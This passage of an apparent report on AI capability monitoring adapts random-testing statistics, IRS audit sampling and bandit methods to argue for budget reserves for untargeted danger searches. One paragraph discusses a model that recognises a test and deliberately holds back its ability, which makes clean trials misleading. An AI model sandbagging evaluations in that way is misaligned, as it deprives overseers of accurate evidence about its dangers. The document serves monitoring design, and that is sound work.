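| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |

For example, if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds to have any chance of covering 90% of the inputs sooner, and even then it may not. In simulations reported in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015), the true break-even ratio at 99% coverage was never above 7, far below the theoretical limit of 37. Real systematic testers also do worse than the ideal one because they can only guess where the class boundaries are.

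The second goal is to find as many faults as possible in a fixed time. In one example, there are 1,000 equal classes, 15 of them faulty, and systematic tests take twice as long as random ones. After 800 units of time, random testing has found about eight faults and systematic testing six. They draw level at 12 faults after 1,600 units, and systematic testing then pulls ahead. More generally, systematic testing can match random testing over a period *n* only if

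*c* ≤ (*n*/*k*) × 1/(1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*)

where *k* is the number of classes and *q* is the share of inputs in the smallest faulty class. The smaller that class, the more a tester can afford to pay for a test that is sure to reach a new one.

In one simulation, most of the 1,000 input classes each contained less than a millionth of the inputs, and the smaller classes were more likely to be faulty. After 10,000 tests, random testing had found fewer than three of the 20 faults on average. Even if each systematic test had taken 100 times as much effort as a random one, systematic testing would have found at least as many faults for the same total effort. Random testing is efficient when faults are spread over a reasonable share of the inputs, but very inefficient when they affect only a tiny share.

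Böhme and Paul also combined the methods in a hybrid tester that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when finding the next new class at random is expected to take longer than one systematic test. If the classes are of equal size and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one, the switch happens once random testing has found 80% of the classes. In the simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both.

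In AI, the cost ratios can be much larger. A task from Lu and colleagues' automated run cost about 34 cents, while the iPhone app trial cost about $1,000, roughly 3,000 times as much. By Böhme and Paul's first formula, a test that much more expensive could be worthwhile only for a tester who needed to cover about 99.99% of the inputs. But the formula assumes that random tests can eventually reach every class, and a single exchange of text can never show whether an agent can get through Apple's review. The cost comparison is useful for choosing between two ways of testing the same ability, but it isn't a reason to reject an expensive test of something the cheaper one cannot test.

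### How random search measures its own gaps

Random testing also lets testers estimate how much they have missed. The simplest method applies when no trial has failed. If each trial has probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. If there are no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

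Showing that a program is highly reliable takes a great many tests. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a program would have to pass about 4.6 million random tests to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses. Passing a typical partition test, with one input from each of 100 classes, gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 25. They believe that no choice of classes, however clever, can make up a difference that large.

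The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If an AI model failed 300 tests of a suspected biological ability, the failures would be decent evidence about that ability but hardly any about its other abilities. The monitor must also recognise the event when it happens, which is difficult if nobody knows what the danger looks like.

The Good–Turing estimate partly avoids that problem. It estimates the chance that the next sample is of an unseen kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. Suppose a monitor sorts the behaviour in the logs of 2,000 randomly chosen tasks into kinds, and finds 30 kinds that appear only once. The chance that the next log shows a new kind is then about 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

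If any one of the 2,000 logs had arrived last, it would have shown a new kind of behaviour only if no other log showed the same kind. That is true of exactly 30 logs.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to software testing. Ecologists who catch a limited number of insects in a forest have to estimate how many species they have missed, and Böhme argued that testers have the same problem. Each test input is like a caught insect, and each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the code or a type of crash, is like a species. The rare species already in the sample indicate how hard it is to find a new one, which helps to estimate what is still missing.

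The method lets testers estimate what share of a program's behaviours they have seen, how many more tests they would need to reach a target, and how much risk of a vulnerability remains when they have found none. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next one will. An error would be just one of the possible new behaviours, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together.

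The rule of three would give a much lower limit for the 2,000 logs, about 0.15%, but it would apply only to a danger the monitor could have recognised in them. The Good–Turing figure of 1.5% covers anything new, including behaviour nobody thought to look for. That makes it more relevant to unmodeled threats, although most new behaviour will be harmless.

Böhme tested the estimates on six security-critical programs, running AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a combined 8.2 months. A fuzzer runs another program on many automatically generated inputs. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting behavior, so its sampling is not purely random. The estimates were still reasonably accurate, and they improved with more tests. This is encouraging for automated AI testing, which also tends to build new tasks from old ones, but six programs are a small sample.

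Estimates of this kind could also help a monitor divide its broad sampling among domains. Böhme notes that Google's large fuzzing service gave each of more than 50 projects roughly equal time, although some stopped producing anything new within hours and others continued for days. A monitor could instead move tests from domains where every log looks familiar to those where new behaviour keeps appearing.

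The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. When GPT-4o tested itself in Lu and colleagues' experiment, it was still finding new tasks near the end of the run, yet the program sorted the tasks it kept into 25 clusters. If the monitor treated each cluster as one kind, and every cluster contained several tasks, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. Software testers can define kinds by the path each input takes through the code. An AI monitor has to choose a classification, and a coarse one will make the search look complete.

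### Where the comparison with AI fails

These guarantees apply to real use only if the tests resemble it. Hamlet and Taylor say that testers can gain confidence in everyday performance only by sampling inputs as ordinary users would supply them. Chen and colleagues point out that testers of a new product often don't know what those inputs will be, and that the inputs vary between users and over time. AI models have an unusually wide range of users, and the most dangerous users behave unlike the rest. If one request in a hundred draws out a harmful ability, 300 random attempts have a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker can make 300 attempts in an afternoon and will not choose them at random. A failure rate that is reassuring for accidents may therefore not be reassuring when someone is trying to cause harm.

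AI models also change between samples, whereas Böhme and Paul assume that the program stays the same throughout the test. Three hundred clean trials on one model are weak evidence about its successor, particularly if the monitor is mainly worried about a sudden new ability. During Active Site's trial, frontier models came out at a rate of about 26 a year. At that rate, a monitor would need 7,800 clean trials a year to keep each model's limit at 1%. That many trials is practical for short automated tasks, but not for long ones that experts have to supervise.

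A severe threat may require many steps to succeed together, and random tests are bad at finding combinations. Böhme and Paul give the example of code that runs only if a certain variable equals 780,234. A random tester might never try that value, but someone who has read the code can test it directly. A threat model can help an AI monitor in the same way, by identifying the exact combination to test. Although Hamlet and Taylor have doubts about partition testing, they call it "the only way to attack" catastrophic failures, because such failures may be too rare for random tests to find in time. They suggest working backwards from the disaster to the inputs that could cause it, much as Wisakanto and colleagues do for AI.

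Testing the steps separately can also hide a dangerous improvement. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the AI Security Institute's simulation of a company network, and each step succeeds independently. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes the attack 72% of the time. Tests of individual steps would show an increase of nine percentage points, which a small sample could easily miss, even though the model had become more than twenty times as likely to finish the attack.

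Finally, an AI model may behave differently when someone tests it. Böhme and Paul assume that an input which causes a failure once will always do so. AI models break this assumption when they answer the same question differently by chance, but testers can deal with that by repeating the question. A model that recognises the test and holds back is a much worse problem, because no number of clean trials can then establish how often it would show the ability outside the test. More trials of the same kind would lower the calculated limit and make the monitor more confident, without bringing the limit any closer to the true rate.

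## Designs that reserve part of the budget for untargeted search

In the example of ten domains, the mixed plan often did best because it kept a few tests in domains that nobody suspected. A real monitor can do this in at least five ways. It can fix a reserve in advance, screen many domains cheaply and examine those that stand out, test unlisted domains in rotation, shift the budget as results come in, or give the reserve to a separate team. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has combined targeted and random tax audits since the 1960s, and its records show what a reserve can achieve and how easily an organisation cuts it.

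### A fixed reserve

The simplest design is to set aside a share of the budget before the year begins and spend it on tasks drawn without any threat model. The IRS does something similar. It selects most of the returns it audits because it predicts that they understate the tax owed, but it also audits a random sample that covers every income group.

The random audits improve the targeted ones, because the IRS uses them to build the formula that picks out suspicious returns. *New Compliance Research Effort Is on Track, but Important Work Remains* (2002), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that 46% of targeted audits led to no change in the tax owed in the year before the IRS first used such formulas, compared with about 19% for returns filed in 1994. But the IRS had cancelled its next random study, so the formula still relied on returns from 1988. The share of targeted audits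 that led to no change rose to 24% for 1998 returns, and the IRS expected it to reach 27% for returns filed in 2005.

In GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996), IRS officials warned that changes in tax law and taxpayers' behaviour could make the formula for selecting returns to audit less accurate unless the IRS ran new random audits. An AI monitor's threat models can go out of date in the same way, and probably much faster.

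The monitor also has to decide how to choose the tasks. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) considers the same problem for investigators who can check only a limited number of card payments. They can learn more per check from payments that the software classifies with low confidence than from random ones, some of which it already classifies with high confidence. But if they check only the low-confidence payments, they will miss the software's high-confidence mistakes. They can compromise by checking mostly low-confidence payments and occasionally a random one. An AI monitor could likewise use most of its reserve where its forecasts are least certain and the rest at random.

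Random selection finds only problems the testers can recognise, which is the weak point of a fixed reserve. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS's random audits for 2014 to 2016 directly implied that individuals underreported $145 billion in tax a year. The IRS raised this estimate to $278 billion after estimating what its best examiners would have found. Even that could be too low, since some kinds of evasion may escape every examiner. In a pilot study, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the regular examiners and generally identified different problems. An AI monitor could run a similar check by having a second team with different expertise read some of the same transcripts.

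### Screening and rotation

A monitor with many unlisted domains can run a short test in each and save deep evaluation for those where the results differ markedly from its forecasts. The IRS planned its random study of 2001 returns in a similar way. It selected about 49,000 returns and first checked them against existing databases. It expected to clear about 8,000 without contacting the taxpayer and to settle another 9,000 by letter, which left about 32,000 for face-to-face audits.

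Limited screening can wrongly clear a case, and then nobody looks at it again. The IRS therefore planned full, line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns in the sample to measure the errors that the less thorough checks introduced. An AI monitor can do the same by occasionally choosing a domain where nothing stood out and evaluating it in depth. If these evaluations keep revealing abilities that the screening missed, the monitor needs to change the screening.

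Rotation tests each domain more thoroughly but less often. Suppose a monitor can run 800 short tasks a quarter and has 40 unlisted domains. If it screens them all, each gets 20 tasks, and by the earlier formula the smallest change it can reliably detect is about 44 percentage points. If it tests five domains a quarter, each gets 160 tasks, and the smallest detectable change falls to about 16 points.

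Under rotation, each domain waits two years for its next test, so a new ability would go untested for a year on average. Rotation therefore suits abilities that develop gradually, while screening is better for sudden jumps. A monitor that rotates should also randomize the order so that developers and attackers cannot predict which domains it will ignore, and should limit how long any domain can wait.

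### Letting results move the money

A monitor that shifts its budget towards productive domains has to balance using what it knows against learning more. Researchers call this the explore-or-exploit problem. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains it with a gambler who can keep playing the slot machine that has paid best so far or try others that might pay better. The tutorial describes spending a fixed share of the time on random machines as a naive solution.

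The greedy strategy, which always chooses the best performer so far, is often worse. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out that the best option may do badly on its first try and never get another. A common remedy is to add to each option's average result a bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) uses a bonus of √(1/*n*) after *n* tries, so an option with four tries gets 0.5 and one with a hundred gets 0.1.

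Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a system can go far wrong if it learns only from what it finds. In their model, a police officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. The chance of visiting each is proportional to its recorded incidents, and every crime the officer discovers adds to that neighbourhood's record. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and the initial records.

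Reports from residents weaken this loop because they arrive regardless of where the officer goes. Suppose the true crime rates in the two neighbourhoods are 1% and 10%, and reports count as much as discoveries. By the formula in the paper, the quieter neighbourhood would get about 5% of visits, compared with 9% if visits were proportional to crime. Without reports, its share would shrink towards zero. Incident reports from users and outside researchers could correct an AI monitor's records in the same way, although many would arrive only after harm had occurred.

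A guaranteed minimum for every option is a more dependable protection. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS on an algorithm that can include one. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, has the following steps:

1. A statistical model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
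2. The algorithm can first select a set number of returns with the highest predictions.
3. It converts the predictions into risk scores. An adjustable setting controls how strongly these scores favour the most promising returns.
4. It sorts the returns into groups with similar scores and gives each group a chance of selection proportional to its average score. Three groups with averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have chances of 60%, 33% and 7%. The user can also set a minimum chance for every group.
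5. It draws a group, then picks a return at random from that group, and repeats this until it has used up the audit budget.
6. After the audits, it gives more weight to returns that were less likely to be chosen. A return with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 returns. This makes the estimate for the whole population unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
7. It retrains the statistical model on the new results and starts again the next year.

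Henderson and colleagues tested the method on data from real random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each strategy could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and the results became available a year later. The researchers measured how much tax each strategy recovered and how accurately it estimated the average underpayment among all taxpayers.

| Strategy | Tax recovered | Average error (bias) | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found less than $200 |
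|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest recovery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

A 10% random reserve cut the bias by almost two thirds and reduced the tax recovered by only about 5%. That loss may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlapped for every strategy except the entirely random one. Adaptive Bin Sampling nearly eliminated the bias, but its individual estimates varied much more.

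These results are encouraging for mixed designs, but AI monitoring is a harder problem. Almost half of the random tax audits found at least $200, while severe AI threats are rare. Tax returns also share a standard form, so auditing one helps predict others. Henderson and colleagues think the greedy strategy did well partly because the available returns changed each year, which caused some unplanned exploration. They warn that this exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

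Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied rarer events in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. In their simulations, an insurer that investigated only the most suspicious claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud. An insurer that chose claims at random, with probability proportional to how suspicious they looked, appeared to learn it. The simulations also tested Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible fraud rate for each group of claims and investigates the group with the highest draw. This method could be slow to learn about groups with little fraud, a serious drawback for a monitor whose targets are rare. The simulations assume that one formula links a claim's features to fraud, but a new kind of AI threat may not fit any formula based on old ones.

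### What to reward when threats are rare

A reserve can look like a failure if a monitor moves money only towards confirmed threats. Suppose a well-run reserve covers ten unlisted domains, each with a 0.5% chance per quarter of producing a confirmed threat. The chance of confirming at least one in a year is only about 18%. If managers halve the reserve after every year without a confirmed threat, the chance that they will cut it to an eighth of its original size after three years is at least 55%.

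The monitor can instead reward tests that reveal mistakes in its forecasts. Before testing a new model, it predicts the pass rate in each domain from the model's general scores. It then records how far the actual rates differ from its predictions. Every test then provides some evidence, even when there is no threat to find. The IRS plans to use a similar measure to help decide whether to keep its new sampling method. According to GAO, it will compare the predicted and actual numbers of audits that find nothing, along with other measures.

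A monitor that spends more on domains where its forecasts are wrong can end up funding domains that are just hard to predict. Henderson and colleagues tested a strategy that favoured tax returns with uncertain predictions. It audited richer taxpayers than the greedy strategy did but recovered no more money, because predictions for high incomes were less accurate in general. A monitor can reduce this problem by favouring domains where its forecasts are improving. If the errors in a domain stay large after several rounds of testing, more tests of the same kind will probably add little information.

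The algorithm also needs a minimum share for each search method. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) sets upper and lower limits on how often its program uses each method, so the program can switch quickly if a rarely used one becomes the best. Likewise, an AI monitor should not drop automated screening after a run of poor results, since the next model may be very different.

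### Who controls the reserve

The fifth design gives the reserve to a team that has its own budget and can choose domains without permission from the people who run the targeted tests. The team reports to the board, so managers launching a product cannot quietly ignore its findings. But a company can easily reorganise an internal team or drop its duties from a framework, as OpenAI did with the search for unknown risks. A separate team can also lose touch with the specialists who could interpret its findings.

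An outside body would be harder to dissolve, but it would depend on developers for access and might have little say over what it tests. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended because outside groups use their own methods, but each evaluation concerns "a particular frontier capability". In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said outside testers provided extra validation "for key risks". A contract for untargeted search would need to let the outside group choose the subject as well as the method.

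One objection to all these designs is that organisations cut the reserve first, and the IRS's history supports this. In October 1995, the IRS indefinitely postponed a study of more than 150,000 returns because of budget concerns and pressure from Congress, taxpayer groups and others. It restarted random audits with about 45,000 returns from 2001, but the annual sample fell to 14,200 by 2015 and 3,400 in 2016. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update due in fall 2025 was still delayed, and that the most recent projections relied partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

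Targeted work can also lose staff. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and 2025.

The parts of the random sample that the IRS kept suggest how to protect a reserve. In 2016 it kept the cases it needed to estimate improper payments, and Henderson and colleagues note that federal agencies must by law produce such estimates. By 2020 the IRS had split its research sample in two. One part, of 1,500 returns, covers the whole population and gives extra attention to new kinds of noncompliance. The other, of 2,500, concentrates on returns likely to yield the most tax. When the pandemic caused a backlog that year, the IRS kept the first part and dropped the second for that year.

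A regulator or funder could similarly require a minimum reserve for AI monitoring, and the monitor could decide in advance which work it would cut last. A smaller reserve is better than none. GAO estimated in 1996 that the IRS could have dropped up to 119,000 of the 153,000 returns in its postponed study and still obtained national data. But smaller samples provide less data on particular groups. The IRS's redesigned sample includes fewer than 500 returns a year that claim a major tax credit for low earners, compared with more than 2,500 before.

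### Escalation, promotion and retirement

The following rules are one way to make sure someone acts on what a reserve finds. The deadlines are for a monitor that plans its budget every quarter.

| Decision | Evidence | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | The pass rate exceeds the forecast by more than chance would produce 5% of the time | Automatic | One week after the first test |
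| Write a threat model | The gap persists on new tasks, and nobody finds leaked answers or scoring errors | Head of the reserve | Three weeks |
| Escalate to targeted measurement | There is a plausible route to severe harm, and the ability would remove a real obstacle for an attacker | A panel from both programmes, with an outside member | Eight weeks |
| Promote to the permanent list | A deep evaluation finds that the model provides meaningful help beyond existing tools | The same panel, with a public explanation | End of the next quarter |
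| Retire from the list | The threat model no longer holds, or another domain's tests cover the same danger | The same panel, unanimously | Yearly review |

If the panel misses a deadline, the domain should move to the next stage automatically. Otherwise a busy panel could drop a threat by never discussing it. The panel should state in advance what result would lead it to promote the domain. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim the test was designed to check and give evidence that the result is valid.

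Some abilities will pass the retest without suggesting any route to severe harm. The monitor can put them on a watch list, a looser version of OpenAI's research categories, and reconsider them when someone reports a related incident. Google DeepMind has added to its framework's list over time. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had added harmful manipulation after researching how AI models manipulate people. An update in April 2026 added tracked capability levels, which are meant to help the company notice less extreme risks sooner.

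Retiring a domain from the permanent list needs stricter rules than adding one, since mistakenly keeping a domain usually only wastes money. A long run of low scores isn't enough to justify retirement, because the next model could score much higher. High scores are also a poor reason. Once every new model passes the tests, the monitor can stop repeating them, but it should spend the money on harder tests or on checking the safeguards. A retired domain should return to the screening programme so that the monitor can notice if retiring it was a mistake.

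### Publishing what the search finds

A successful search for unforeseen dangers may also help attackers, who can learn what to try from a report on a new hazard. The risk is greater than with listed hazards, for which defenders may already have safeguards. Critics could reasonably prefer that nobody look for a dangerous ability that no attacker has noticed.

That argument is strongest when the ability is hard to find and defenders have no remedy. It is weaker when many people use the model, since they may discover the ability anyway. The monitor can also warn defenders first, as Kapoor and colleagues did with Apple, or withhold details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

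A monitor could adopt a similar rule for every new hazard. It would inform the developer at once, and then the organisations that could prevent the harm. It would publish a general description by a fixed date, leaving out working methods while they remained dangerous. It would need the agreement of someone outside the monitor to delay publication past that date. Without a deadline, other monitors might never learn which domain to test, and nobody could judge whether the reserve was finding anything.

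### Two quarters of an invented plan

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor has 100 units to spend each quarter. It gives 70 to listed domains and keeps a reserve of 30, near the low end of the range that came out best in the decision model. One unit pays for 40 short automated tasks.

In the first quarter, the monitor spends 15 units of the reserve on screening a new AI model, with 20 tasks in each of 30 unlisted domains. It spends another 5 units on open-ended testing by experts and keeps the last 10 for following up surprises. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the monitor forecasts a pass rate of 20% in every domain. The monitor retests any domain where the model passes at least eight of the 20 tasks. If all the forecasts are right, chance alone will trigger about one retest per quarter.

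Three domains reach eight passes. In each, the monitor gives the model 100 new tasks, using 2.5 units of the budget, and requires at least 30 passes. If the forecast were right, the model would pass that many by chance only about 1% of the time.

- **Transcribing music:** the model passed eight tasks in the screening but only 21 of 100 in the retest. The monitor treats the first result as a false alarm and drops it.
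- **Scheduling freight trains:** the model passed nine tasks and then 38 of 100, so the improvement is real. An analyst writes a threat model in which attackers disrupt supplies, but finds that cheap commercial software already does this kind of planning. The panel returns the domain to ordinary screening.
- **Planning repairs to electricity grids:** the model passed 11 tasks and then 52 of 100. The analyst realises that saboteurs without engineering training might use the same skill to work out which few substations to attack. The panel escalates this domain to targeted measurement.

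The two threat models cost 1.25 units each, which uses up the follow-up money.

In the second quarter, the monitor runs a trial of the grid threat model. It pays the 12 units from the targeted budget, because if the money came from the untargeted budget, every discovery would leave less for finding the next one. Sixty volunteers without engineering training try to plan a widespread blackout on a fictional grid, half using the AI model and half using existing software. The panel has agreed to promote the domain if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups is entirely above zero.

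Eighteen of the 30 volunteers with the model succeed, compared with eight of the 30 without it, a difference of 33 percentage points with an interval from about 10 to 57. The panel adds the domain to the permanent list and sets a capability threshold. If only ten had succeeded with the model, the interval would have run from about −16 to 30 points. A large effect would still have been possible, so the panel would have extended the trial once before deciding whether to drop the domain.

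| Use of the budget | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Listed domains | 70 | 58 |
| Trial of the grid threat model | 0 | 12 |
| Screening | 15 | 15 |
| Open-ended expert testing | 5 | 12.5 |
| Retests | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Writing threat models | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The monitor also adjusts its screening in the second quarter, when another new model arrives. A new unlisted domain replaces electricity grids. Each of the 30 domains gets at least ten tasks, and the six with the largest forecasting errors get 50 more each. Only one domain stands out, and it fails its retest. The monitor spends the remaining 7.5 units of follow-up money on expert testing instead of returning them to the targeted budget.

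This adjustment makes a real rise in ability easier to miss. If the true pass rate in an unlisted domain had risen from 20% to 40%, the first quarter's 20 tasks would have had a 58% chance of triggering a retest. With only ten tasks and a trigger of five passes, the chance falls to 37%. If both models had the higher pass rate and the domain received only the minimum number of tasks in the second quarter, the chance of triggering at least one retest over the two quarters would have been about 74%.
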